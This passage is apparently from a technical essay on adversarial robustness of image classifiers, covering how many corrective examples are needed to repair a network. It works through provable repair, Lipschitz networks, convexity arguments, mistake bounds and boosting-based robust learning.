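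Restricting the set of possible classifiers has a similarly large effect on the number of training inputs needed to find a robust one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) prove in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that if a finite family contains a robust classifier for the task, this number grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. If each of the 162,710 weights takes 32 bits, the family has 2 to the power of about 5.2 million members, so the logarithm is in the millions. This isn't a bound on corrective examples, because Bubeck and colleagues assume that the learner can check the whole ball around each training input. Their learner may also need exponential time.

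Staying close to the original weights also has a drawback. If the original network already has a gap of at least δ at every corrective example, the optimal solution is to change nothing, and all its adversarial examples remain. A million such points would achieve less than the single corner did in the toy classifier. An existing error goes away only if a corrective example protects that point directly, or if weight changes that correct another point happen to correct it too.

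## Classifiers whose form makes a few points enough

The covering bound is so large because it has to hold for every function with Lipschitz constant L, and most of those functions are very different from the classifiers people train. Knowing more about the classifier can reduce the number of examples needed from a number thousands of digits long to a few thousand, or to zero.

### One corner per rival label

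In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The gap between the true label and one particular rival then has the same form:

gap = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d_m x_m + c

where dᵢ is the difference between the two labels' coefficients for coordinate i. Each coordinate contributes separately, so an attacker who wants the smallest gap lowers xᵢ by ε wherever dᵢ is positive and raises it by ε wherever dᵢ is negative. This leads to one known corner of the perturbation ball, where the gap is

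gap at the clean input − ε(|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_m|)

If this number is positive, the rival scores lower than the true label everywhere in the ball. For the toy classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂, the number is 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, the gap we found at (0.4, 0.9). A digit classifier has nine rivals for each true label, so nine of the ball's 2⁷⁸⁴ corners are enough to check the whole ball.

This works for a fixed classifier. Correcting the classifier changes the dᵢ, and if one of them changes sign, the worst corner moves. That didn't happen in the toy example, but it does with these scores, for the same training input (0.5, 0.8) with true label A:

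- score for A: 6x₁
- score for B: 0.1x₂ + 2.8

The worst corner is again (0.4, 0.9), with a gap of −0.49. Suppose we require a gap of 0.01 there and make the smallest change to the six weights that achieves it. The new scores are approximately

- score for A: 6.051x₁ + 0.114x₂ + 0.127
- score for B: −0.051x₁ − 0.014x₂ + 2.673

| Corner | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.9) | −0.49 | 0.010 |
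| (0.4, 0.7) | −0.47 | −0.016 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.73 | 1.20 |

Raising x₂ used to help B slightly, but now it helps A. So the attacker lowers x₂ instead, and the classifier gets (0.4, 0.7) wrong.

Requiring a gap at all four corners would prevent this, because a linear gap is smallest at a corner whatever the weights are. But with m inputs there are 2ᵐ corners. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids listing them by adding a variable vᵢ for each input. If xᵢ ranges from l to h, the smallest value of dᵢxᵢ is either dᵢl or dᵢh, so we require vᵢ to be no larger than either product, and the sum of all the vᵢ plus c to be at least δ. For a digit this takes 2 × 784 + 1 = 1,569 linear inequalities per rival, which together are equivalent to requiring the gap at all 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

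### The linear regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. These regions have flat sides, and the part of a perturbation ball inside one is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Within each polytope, the gap between the correct class's score and any rival's is linear, so it is smallest at a corner. If the network classifies every corner of every polytope correctly, it is correct throughout the ball.

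Corrections complicate this, because changing a weight moves the regions as well as the scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) solved this problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* by splitting the network into two copies. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The second computes the scores using that on/off pattern, so changing only its weights leaves the regions where they are. If the change is also limited to one layer, the scores at any given input depend linearly on the changed weights, and a linear program can find the smallest change that gives the required outputs at all the corners.

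Their small example has one input and one output. The output is −0.5 at the input 0.5 and −1 at both 1 and 1.5, and two regions meet at 1. The task is to keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Only the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 need checking, because the output is linear between them. The input 1 is checked twice, once for each region, because the repaired network's output can jump there. The solver lowers one weight by 0.2, which changes the three outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, so the whole interval now meets the requirement.

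Sotoudeh and Thakur call this provable repair. Their algorithm either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that makes the network meet the specification at all of the infinitely many points, or proves that no change to that layer of the split network can. It runs in time polynomial in the number of corners, whereas repairing even a single layer of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard.

They tested the repair method on a digit classifier that got only about 20% of foggy images right. Each specification required the label to stay correct along a straight line from a clean MNIST image to a foggy version of it. Ten lines gave 1,730 corners and a hundred gave 16,024. Repairing the last layer for all hundred lines took 18 seconds. Accuracy on a separate set of foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 5.9 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same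 number of sampled points did better on both measures with one choice of settings and much worse with another, and it did not guarantee correct labels along the rest of each line.

A digit's perturbation ball has 784 dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of regions to grow roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the dimension, and they could list the regions only in one or two dimensions. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space rather than the whole space. Even if a digit's ball lay inside a single region, it would still have 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

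Later methods try to avoid one or both of these lists. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a small patch network for each faulty region, which leaves the rest of the input space almost untouched. The patches add many parameters, and the corrections don't extend beyond the patched regions. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Tao, Nawas and colleagues patched 500 regions this way. The network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and did no better on similar images.

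Tao and colleagues' own method keeps the network's original structure. Correcting only the corners of a polytope isn't enough if the polytope spans several regions. In one of their examples, the output has to stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. After a repair at the two ends, the output is 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.532 at the input 2. The method therefore first adjusts the weights until the whole polytope lies in one region, and then corrects the corners. This removes the need to list regions, but the method still needs a list of all the corners. Tao and colleagues used it to repair the aircraft network for its entire valid input space, which they divided into 27,600 pieces. The repair took 102 seconds and produced a network that provably meets five safety properties. Listing the corners was feasible there because a five-dimensional box has only 32, but the ball around an image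 of a digit has far too many for the method to work.

Tao and Thakur removed that list too. They track the range of values each unit can take as the input varies over the ball, rather than individual points, and write the ranges as linear inequalities in the new weights. To keep the inequalities linear, they allow all the weights to change in the first edited layer but only the constants in later layers. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so the linear program may have no solution even when a repair exists. If it has one, the resulting repair is guaranteed over the whole ball without using any corrective examples.

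Tao and Thakur edited a network that misclassified 50 foggy CIFAR-10 photographs. The edit took 88 seconds and made the network provably correct throughout the perturbation ball around each photograph. An earlier method by Tao and colleagues did this for 5 of the 50. Fine-tuning the network until a verifier confirmed the result also fixed all 50, but it lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images from 79.2% to between 57% and 74%, whereas Tao and Thakur's edit lowered it to 75.3%. The balls had a radius ε of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the radius Zhao and Kronqvist use for CIFAR-10.

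The edit's guarantee covers only the chosen balls, and the network became slightly less robust elsewhere. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images on which it was provably robust and correct, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the edit again fixed all 50 chosen images, but certified accuracy fell from 20.5% to 16.8%.

More recent work applies similar ideas to other requirements. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces limits on a network's gradients. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the final layer that makes a network treat similar inputs alike. When someone adds a new unsafe area, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adjusts only the final layer of the network that certifies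 a controller's safety.

The general problem remains hard. Wurm asks whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet its specification. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, this problem is at most one level above NP in the hierarchy of complexity classes. Wurm conjectures that it is as hard as any problem at that level.

### When the clean input is enough

A training input whose score gap exceeds 2Lε needs no corrective examples, but L is far too large in ordinary networks for this to be useful. Researchers therefore design networks to have a small L and train them to have large score gaps.

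The usual target is L = 1 in straight-line distance. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch distances by at most a factor of the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU units never stretch distances, so if every matrix's largest singular value is at most 1, the whole network doesn't stretch them either.

In these networks the required gap is smaller than 2ε. The factor of 2 allows for the true label's score and a rival's both changing at the full rate. In the networks that Prach and Lampert use, this can't happen, because the limit applies to all the scores together. Suppose the input moves by a distance t. If we treat the list of scores as a point in space, that point also moves by at most t. So if the true label's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then

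a² + b² ≤ t²

The sum a + b is largest when a and b both equal t/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·t. A gap of more than √2·ε at the clean input is therefore enough. Prach and Lampert credit this result to Tsuzuku and colleagues. For ε = 36/255, a common choice, the required gap is 0.20 instead of 0.28.

The saving disappears in the max norm, where a and b can both equal t.

With this kind of network, certifying an input takes a single evaluation and no attack or verifier. The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest mistake. Brau and colleagues explain that, with two labels, the radius equals that distance if the gap, scaled to have L = 1, changes at exactly the maximum rate on the way to the boundary. Wherever the gap changes more slowly, the certificate underestimates the distance.

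That is one reason to prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve every distance. A matrix that shrinks many directions and stretches none also satisfies L = 1, but several such layers may erase most of the differences between inputs, making the gaps small. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary gradient step makes them slightly non-orthogonal. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), this has been a major obstacle to building large networks of this kind, and most existing ones have at most 32 million parameters.

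LipNeXt makes each update along the set of orthogonal matrices. The exact update is slow to compute, but the steps are small, so a few terms of a series approximate it well. To keep the approximation errors from accumulating, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass over the training data.

Image networks normally also use small sliding filters, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel filter preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore replaces the filters with one-position shifts of parts of its data.

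With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters, and performance was still improving with size. They report the best certified accuracy so far on nearly all their tests with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at ε = 1.

All of these results are for straight-line distance, so they are less informative about the cubes in the rest of this discussion. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the corners of a cube are √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from its centre as its faces. A certificate for a straight-line distance of 36/255 covers a cube of only ε ≈ 0.65/255, compared with the 8/255 in Zhao and Kronqvist's experiments.

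For the max norm, recent work mostly uses ordinary ReLU networks and trains them to be easy to verify. The basic technique passes the lowest and highest possible values of every input through the network, layer by layer, and trains on the worst scores that the resulting ranges allow. This makes the networks certifiable by a verifier but lowers their accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine this technique with training on PGD examples, where the network learns to match the predictions that another, adversarially trained network makes on the clean inputs. They report the best certified accuracy to date on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 percentage points more than with a related way of imitating the other network. Their training uses attacks, but the certificates don't depend on them, because a verifier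 checks the finished network.

Training a network that needs no adversarial examples can still be hard, because its scores can change only slowly as the input changes, and training must produce large gaps between them. Prach and Lampert find that such networks are flexible enough to fit their training data robustly, which is all that local robustness requires, and that the difficulty is with new inputs.

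### No more examples than weights

The last case concerns how the constraints depend on the weights rather than the input. A constraint is convex in the weights if, whenever two sets of weights satisfy it, every set on the line segment between them does too. Requiring a gap of at least δ at a fixed corrective example is a convex constraint if the scores are linear in the weights. The scores are linear in the weights for a linear classifier, and for any network with a linear last layer if fine-tuning changes only that layer.

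Let p be the number of weights that can change, and let w* be the weights closest to the original weights ŵ that satisfy a finite list of constraints, however long. Then some set of at most p of those constraints is enough to determine w*.

The proof uses Helly's theorem. It concerns a finite collection of convex sets in p-dimensional space, and states that if every p + 1 of them have a point in common, then all of them do. Take the sets of weights that satisfy each constraint, and add one more set: all the weights that are strictly closer to ŵ than w* is. This extra set is a ball, so it is convex. No point can lie in all of these sets, because it would satisfy every constraint and be closer to ŵ than the optimum. By Helly's theorem, some p + 1 of the sets already have no point in common. The ball must be one of them, since the others all contain w*. The remaining p constraints therefore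 exclude everything closer than w* on their own, and w* is the optimal solution for those p constraints alone. (It is the only one, because the midpoint between two equally close solutions would be closer still.)

This argument doesn't use the input dimension. The argument assumes a finite list, but the corners of the balls are enough for a linear classifier, and the corners of the linear regions are enough for the last layer of a ReLU network. The regions' corners don't move because the earlier layers determine them. For the usual losses, requiring the training loss not to rise adds one more convex set and doesn't increase the bound.

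A linear digit classifier has 785 weights for each of ten labels, so at most 7,850 corrective examples determine the smallest correction for all 60,000 training images together. The last layer of Zhao and Kronqvist's larger MNIST network has 100 inputs and ten labels, so it has 1,010 weights. If only this layer changes, 1,010 examples are enough, compared with about 10²³⁶ for a single image when 2Lε/δ = 2. But there may be no solution, because the earlier layers may turn a clean digit and a slightly changed one into such different inputs that no last layer can give both the same label without making mistakes elsewhere.

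When all the layers can change, the constraints are no longer convex, as Zhao and Kronqvist point out about their own problem, and the bound fails. Suppose there is a single weight, which starts at 0, and ten constraints. The first rules out sizes below 1, the second sizes between 0.9 and 2, the third sizes between 1.9 and 3, and so on up to 10. The smallest weight that satisfies all ten has size 10. Without the third constraint, the weight could stop at 2, and dropping any of the others also allows a solution closer to 0, so all ten are necessary even though there is only one weight. Something similar can happen in a ReLU network, because the gap at a fixed input can rise and fall repeatedly as a single weight grows and units switch on and off.

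Even in the convex case, we can't use the theorem to choose the examples, because its proof starts from w*, which we know only after solving the full problem. The original weights can also mislead us. For the classifier with scores 6x₁ and 0.1x₂ + 2.8, an attack that found the worst point would pick the corner (0.4, 0.9), but correcting that corner left a mistake at (0.4, 0.7). If we instead require only a gap of 0.01 at (0.4, 0.7), the smallest change also raises the gap at (0.4, 0.9) to 0.031 and the whole square is safe, so this one example is enough.

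One way around this is to choose points at random. Calafiore and Campi developed this idea in the mid-2000s for the design of control systems, under the name of the scenario approach. Suppose we draw N + 1 random points from the perturbation balls, solve the convex problem using the first N, and test the solution on the last. The last point can violate its constraint only if leaving it out changes the solution for all N + 1 points. At most p of the points have this property, and each point is equally likely to be the last. The probability of a violation is therefore at most

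p / (N + 1)

With p = 1,010, about 101,000 random points bring this down to 1%, again regardless of the input dimension.

This guarantee may be enough for control systems that face random disturbances. It is weak for local robustness, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random, and in 784 dimensions the misclassified part of a ball can be so small that millions of random points would all miss it.

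## Choosing each corrective example against the current classifier

Building a cover requires choosing every corrective example in advance, including the many that the classifier would have classified correctly anyway. Instead, we can have an attacker search for a point that fools the current classifier, correct the classifier at that point, and repeat until the attacker finds no more. The number of corrections then depends on how many mistakes a learner can make before it has learned the task. For some learners, that number is small even when the cover is enormous.

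### Every successful attack is a mistake

In online learning, a learner receives inputs one at a time. It predicts each label, finds out the true one, and may change its classifier before the next input. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of mistakes the learner makes, for any sequence of inputs that some classifier in a given class labels entirely correctly.

The attack loop fits this description because the attacker supplies only points that the current classifier gets wrong, so each correction counts as a mistake. If the class contains a classifier that is correct on every point in the perturbation balls, the number of corrections can't exceed the mistake bound. This limit doesn't depend on the number of training inputs or the number of small cubes needed to cover their balls.

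The perceptron, a learner from the 1950s, has a mistake bound that is easy to derive. It uses a list of weights w to label an input x as A if the weighted sum w·x is positive and as B if it is negative. A sum of zero counts as a mistake. The weights start at zero. After a mistake at a point z, the perceptron adds z to w if the true label is A and subtracts z from w if the true label is B. The boundary between the labels passes through the origin, but giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1 allows other boundaries too.

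Suppose that no perturbed input is longer than R, measured in straight-line distance from the origin. Suppose also that some weights u of length 1 classify all the perturbed inputs with a margin of γ, so that u·z is at least γ when the label is A and at most −γ when it is B. Two quantities then grow at different speeds:

- Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so after k corrections w·u ≥ kγ.
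- Each correction changes the squared length of w by ±2w·z + ‖z‖². The first term can't be positive, because z was a mistake, and the second is at most R². So after k corrections ‖w‖² ≤ kR².

Since u has length 1, w·u can't exceed ‖w‖. Therefore kγ ≤ √k·R, which gives

k ≤ (R/γ)²

With R = 10 and γ = 1 there are at most 100 corrections, whether the input has two coordinates or two million.

For example, take one training input at (1, 2) with label A and one at (2, 1) with label B, and let ε = 0.2. The weights u = (−1, 1)/√2 have a margin of 0.42 on the perturbed inputs, and the longest perturbed input has length 2.51, so the bound is 34 corrections. If the attacker goes back and forth between the two balls, the perceptron needs six:

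| Correction | Point | True label | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | A | (1.0, 2.0) |
| 2 | (2.2, 1.2) | B | (−1.2, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1.2, 1.8) | A | (0.0, 2.6) |
| 4 | (2.2, 1.2) | B | (−2.2, 1.4) |
| 5 | (1.2, 1.8) | A | (−1.0, 3.2) |
| 6 | (1.8, 1.2) | B | (−2.8, 2.0) |

The final weights classify every point in both squares correctly. For a linear classifier, the worst point in a square is always a known corner, so the attacker always finds a mistake if one exists, and we could run this procedure on real data.

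The bound can still depend on the dimension m through the margin. Changing every coordinate by ε can lower u·x by as much as ε√m, which is 2.8 for a digit image with ε = 0.1. A linear classifier that separates the clean images by a wide margin may have no margin on the perturbed ones, and then the bound doesn't apply.

### Keeping the earlier corrections

Corrections 2 and 4 in the table are at the same point, and so are 3 and 5, because a perceptron can undo an old correction when it makes a new one. Zhao and Kronqvist's correction problem instead keeps every corrective example as a constraint and minimizes the distance from the original weights, ŵ. When the scores are linear in the weights, this version also has a limit.

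Let w_k be the solution after k corrections. The next solution, w_{k+1}, satisfies the same constraints and one more. The constraints are convex and w_k is the closest point to ŵ that satisfies the first k of them, so the angle at w_k between ŵ and w_{k+1} is at least a right angle, and by Pythagoras

‖w_{k+1} − ŵ‖² ≥ ‖w_k − ŵ‖² + ‖w_{k+1} − w_k‖²

The new corrective example fooled the classifier at w_k, so its gap has to rise from zero or less to at least δ. If no gap changes by more than G per unit of change in the weights, the step from w_k to w_{k+1} has a length of at least δ/G. Each correction therefore adds at least (δ/G)² to the squared distance from ŵ. That distance can never exceed D, the distance from ŵ to some weights that satisfy the constraints throughout every ball. So

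k ≤ (DG/δ)²

For the classifier with scores 6x₁ and 0.1x₂ + 2.8, the worst corner moved after the first correction. The smallest change that corrects both corners makes the whole square safe, so the loop ends after two corrections. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 3,000 corrections.

A small δ makes the limit much weaker. If DG = 1, then δ = 0.01 allows ten thousand corrections, and Zhao and Kronqvist's suggested 0.00001 allows ten billion. Ten billion is tiny next to a covering number with thousands of digits, but it is still a lot of corrections, and an unhelpful attacker can cause this kind of slow progress. Suppose the input has one coordinate, x, the gap for label A is x − θ, and only θ can change. It starts at 0.48, and the ball around a training input with label A runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the attacker returns the worst point, 0.4, one correction is enough. If it always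 returns the mistake closest to the boundary, each correction moves θ by only 0.00001, so about 8,000 are needed.

For a network in which all the layers can change, the constraints aren't convex, and neither derivation works.

### Thresholds without a margin

The margin is necessary because without it there is no limit on how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose each classifier labels a number between 0 and 1 as A if it is at least θ and B otherwise. The attacker starts at 0.5. If the learner predicts A, the attacker declares the true label to be B, so θ must be above 0.5, and the next point is 0.75. If the learner predicts B, the true label is A and the next point is 0.25. Each point halves the interval in which θ can lie but never empties it, so the attacker can make any learner wrong any number of times in a row while some threshold still agrees with every label given.

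If the points labelled A and the points labelled B are at least 0.001 apart, this game ends quickly. Suppose the learner knows that 0 is a B and 1 is an A, and always places θ halfway between the highest known B and the lowest known A. Each mistake at least halves that interval, which can't become shorter than 0.001, so there are at most nine mistakes. Finite precision also limits the number of mistakes. A threshold stored in 32 bits has about four billion possible values, and halving the remaining values with each mistake leaves only one after 32 mistakes.

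The attacker's strategy is a tree. Each node holds an input, and the true label decides which branch comes next:

```
                   0.5
              A /       \ B
           0.25           0.75
         A /  \ B       A /  \ B
   θ ≤ 0.25    |         |    θ > 0.75
       0.25 < θ ≤ 0.5   0.5 < θ ≤ 0.75
```

The Littlestone dimension of a class of classifiers is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in the class. An attacker who walks down such a tree can make any deterministic learner wrong at every level, so no such learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the dimension. Nick Littlestone proved in 1987 that some learner never makes more mistakes than that. The dimension is log₂ n, rounded down, for n thresholds and infinite for the class of all thresholds on a line.

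The dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. This is because we can predict each label by a majority vote of the classifiers that agree with all the corrections so far, and each wrong prediction rules out at least half of them. For Zhao and Kronqvist's larger MNIST network with 32-bit weights, the logarithm is about 5.2 million. So if some choice of weights makes that network robust around all the training images, about 5.2 million corrections are enough, whereas covering the ball around a single image can take 10²³⁶ examples.

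Nobody can run this vote, since it involves more networks than anyone could store. The result is also a majority vote of networks rather than one network, so it doesn't limit how many corrections ordinary fine-tuning needs.

### With a perfect attack oracle

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) use mistake bounds to study learners that don't know which perturbations are allowed. The learner has training inputs, each with one of two labels, and can use a perfect attack oracle, the idealised attacker that never misses an adversarial example.

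Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

1. Start with the first classifier of an online learner.
2. Go through the training inputs in order and send each one to the oracle with the current classifier.
3. If the oracle returns a misclassified point, give that point to the online learner with its true label, and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Repeat the pass until one finds no mistakes.

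With the best online learner, the number of corrections is at most the Littlestone dimension d. Every pass except the last leads to at least one correction, so n training inputs require at most about n × d oracle calls. The theorem gives exactly n × d, which leaves out the final clean pass. With 60,000 training inputs and a mistake bound of 100, the loop makes at most 100 corrections but may need about six million oracle calls.

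Few corrections also mean that the classifier does well on new inputs. CycleRobust's final classifier depends only on the training inputs that led to a correction, because the learner changes nothing when it is right. Running the algorithm on those inputs alone would produce the same classifier, so the rest of the training set serves as a test that the classifier has passed. Montasser and colleagues turn this into a bound. After at most k corrections, and except with probability q, the share of new inputs with a mistake somewhere in their perturbation sets is at most

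2(k ln 4 + ln(1/q)) / (n − 2k)

For k = 100, n = 60,000 and q = 1%, the bound is about 0.5%. For the MNIST network's 5.2 million corrections, the bound would be uninformative without more than ten million training images. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was robust on its training images but often not on new ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since nobody has shown that ordinary adversarial training has a small mistake bound.

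A more complicated algorithm in the same paper needs a number of training inputs that depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity instead of the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds on a line, because no threshold gives the label A to the smaller of two numbers and B to the larger. However, the number of oracle calls can grow exponentially with the square of the VC dimension.

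The paper is inconsistent about how many oracle calls are unavoidable. Its summary table gives a lower bound proportional to the Littlestone dimension d, seemingly for every class. The theorem uses a different quantity, the largest number T of thresholds that the class contains, and proves that some problems need at least

½ log₂(T − 1)

oracle calls, even if the learner knows exactly how the clean inputs are distributed. Since T is at least log₂ d rounded down, the bound for an arbitrary class is only of order log log d. For a dimension of one million it comes to about two calls. The stronger bound in the table holds for a class that consists of thresholds. A million thresholds have a Littlestone dimension of 19, and the theorem requires about ten calls. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, repeats the table's version, but the 2021 paper's own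 text lists a proportional bound for every class as an open question.

Even the weak bound is infinite when d is infinite, so a class is learnable in this way only if it has a finite mistake bound. In the proof, the perturbation set is one of T possibilities, and the learner can identify it only by querying the oracle. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to a learner that already knows the perturbations form a cube of radius ε.

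### With attacks that can fail

PGD can miss mistakes that a perfect oracle would find, but every point it does find is still a mistake. The mistake bound therefore limits the total number of successful attacks by any attacker or combination of attackers. If a learner with a bound of 100 has corrected 60 mistakes found by PGD, later attacks of any kind can succeed at most 40 more times in total, provided the class contains a classifier that is right at all the points the attacks use.

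We lose the guarantee at the end, because a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. The learner attacks fresh inputs, corrects the classifier after each successful attack, and stops when one classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. That classifier will rarely fail against the same attacker on new inputs.

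If an attacker can fool a classifier on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that 918 fresh attacks all fail is about one in ten thousand. With a mistake bound of 100, the learner considers at most 101 classifiers, so the chance that any classifier this vulnerable survives its attacks is below 1%. The learner needs at most about 93,000 attacks in all. This guarantee assumes that the attacker's method stays the same, and it does not cover stronger attacks.

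### Calling an ordinary learner

Most learning methods have no mistake bound, only a guarantee that, given enough labelled examples from a distribution, they will usually return a classifier that makes few errors on it. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) ask how many times one must call such a learner to get a robust classifier.

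The method uses boosting, starting from a list of all the allowed perturbations of every training input, each with the same weight. In each round it draws a sample according to the weights, trains the ordinary learner on it, and lowers the weights of the points that the new classifier gets right. Later classifiers therefore concentrate on the points that earlier ones got wrong. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers. For a list of N points, 112 ln N rounds are enough to ensure that, at each point, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right.

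The number of calls depends on the logarithm of |U|, the number of perturbations of each input, so it is far smaller than |U| itself. If we use the cover of a digit's ball at r = ε/2, |U| is 2⁷⁸⁴ and its base-2 logarithm is 784. For 60,000 training images, 112 ln N is then about 62,000 calls. To extend the guarantee to new inputs, Montasser and colleagues run one boosting procedure inside another, which takes on the order of log²|U| calls, and 784² is about 615,000. They also show that some problems need at least log|U| / log(2/e) calls, where e is the permitted error rate. For e = 1% and the same |U|, this minimum is 103 calls.

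These are calls, not corrective examples. The list still contains 60,000 × 2⁷⁸⁴ points, and the method must store and update a weight for each one, so its running time and memory grow in proportion to |U|. Montasser and colleagues point out that we wouldn't need the list if we could sample perturbations directly according to their weights. But the points with the largest weights are the ones that most earlier classifiers got wrong, and finding them is much like the problem an attacker faces.

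Even with a perfect attack oracle, an ordinary learner still needs at least |U| oracle calls in the worst case. The proof uses a learner that fits everything it has seen but always picks a threshold that reveals as little as possible about the rest. The boundary that needed 8,000 corrections to move by 0.08 behaved similarly.

A majority vote that is right at every point of the cover can still be wrong elsewhere in the ball. The covering argument needs scores that change slowly, but a majority vote can change abruptly between two neighbouring points. One way to fix this is to give every input the label that the vote assigns to the nearest point in the cover. That point may lie slightly outside the ball, so the vote must also be right in a slightly larger ball.

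### Comparing with a slightly larger radius

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, build this extra room into the goal. They still require robustness at radius ε, but compare the learner with the best classifier in the class at radius (1 + κ)ε, where κ is the tolerance. They argue that the exact radius is somewhat arbitrary. For example, someone who asks for robustness at ε = 0.1 rarely has a reason to prefer it to 0.11.

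Tolerance reduces the number of training inputs needed for robustness on new inputs. Without it, the best general bound on that number grows exponentially with the VC dimension, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) explain in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. They also prove that any learner that sees perturbations only around its training inputs, as adversarial training does, can fail on new inputs for some perturbation sets, even though a different learner would succeed.

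The first method of Ashtiani and colleagues, which resembles a common practice, moves each training input to a random point in the larger ball and trains an ordinary learner once on the moved inputs. It then labels any input by a majority vote of the classifier's answers in a small ball of radius κε around it. Without tolerance, this method can fail even when the inputs lie on a line. If one input is at −1, another with the other label is at 1, and perturbations can reach any distance less than 1, the only robust threshold is exactly 0. A random point has no chance of landing there, so the moved inputs don't give the learner the threshold's exact location.

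With tolerance the method works, but it needs an enormous number of training inputs. The small ball has only a fraction (κ/(1 + κ))ᵐ of the larger ball's volume. To be sure that the vote is correct in every small ball, the classifier's error rate on random points must be below a third of that fraction. This multiplies the number of training inputs by about (1 + 1/κ)ᵐ, which for a digit and κ = 0.1 is 11⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸¹⁶.

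Their second method uses boosting to reach such a tiny error rate. The error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of 11⁷⁸⁴, which is about 1,880. Apart from smaller factors, the number of training inputs is then proportional to m ln(1 + 1/κ) and to the VC dimension, so it grows linearly with the input dimension m instead of exponentially.

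*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gets a similar result without boosting. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner pick the classifier in the class with the fewest failures at the larger radius on the training set, and smooth it with the same small majority votes. In a second version they lay a grid over the whole input space, pick the classifier that does best on the grid points in the larger balls, and give every input the label of its nearest grid point. If the grid has a point within κε of every input, the nearest grid point to any input in the original ball lies in the larger ball, which closes the gap in the covering argument.

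The cover still has roughly 11⁷⁸⁴ grid points for each digit when κ = 0.1, but the number of training inputs depends only on the logarithm of that figure, about 2,700 in base 2. The theorem assumes a procedure that can find the best classifier on all those grid points, and it doesn't account for the computation this requires.

CycleRobust could do that, given a perfect oracle for the larger balls and a class with a finite mistake bound. Tolerance can also help with the mistake bound. If some classifier is right at radius (1 + κ)ε, then every point within ε of a training input is at least κε away from a mistake, which restores the margin that thresholds and perceptrons need. For example, if a linear classifier with its boundary through the origin separates two digits at that radius, and ε and κ are both 0.1, then the margin on the perturbed images is at least 0.01. No perturbed image has a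 norm above 30.8, so a perceptron makes at most about 9.5 million corrections, however many training images there are.

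## Whether correcting more of the ball makes a classifier safer

Zhao and Kronqvist aim to improve a classifier's robustness rather than guarantee it, which would require ruling out every adversarial example. They argue that improvement takes far fewer corrective examples because the examples have to cover only part of each perturbation ball. This treats robustness as a matter of volume, but in hundreds of dimensions volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

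### The argument from volume

For a training input x that the classifier gets right, let R(x) be the share of the perturbation ball's volume in which it gives the same answer. This is the chance that a uniformly random point in the ball keeps the correct label. For the toy classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂, R is 15/16 at (0.5, 0.8), and the repair raises it to 1. Zhao and Kronqvist call one network strictly more robust than another if both classify the same training inputs correctly and its R(x) is at least as high at all of those inputs and higher at one or more.

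Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A network that is far from robust has R(x) near zero at many training inputs.
2. After fine-tuning, each corrective example has a small neighbourhood in which the answer is correct.
3. Where R(x) is near zero, a few such neighbourhoods are enough to raise it.
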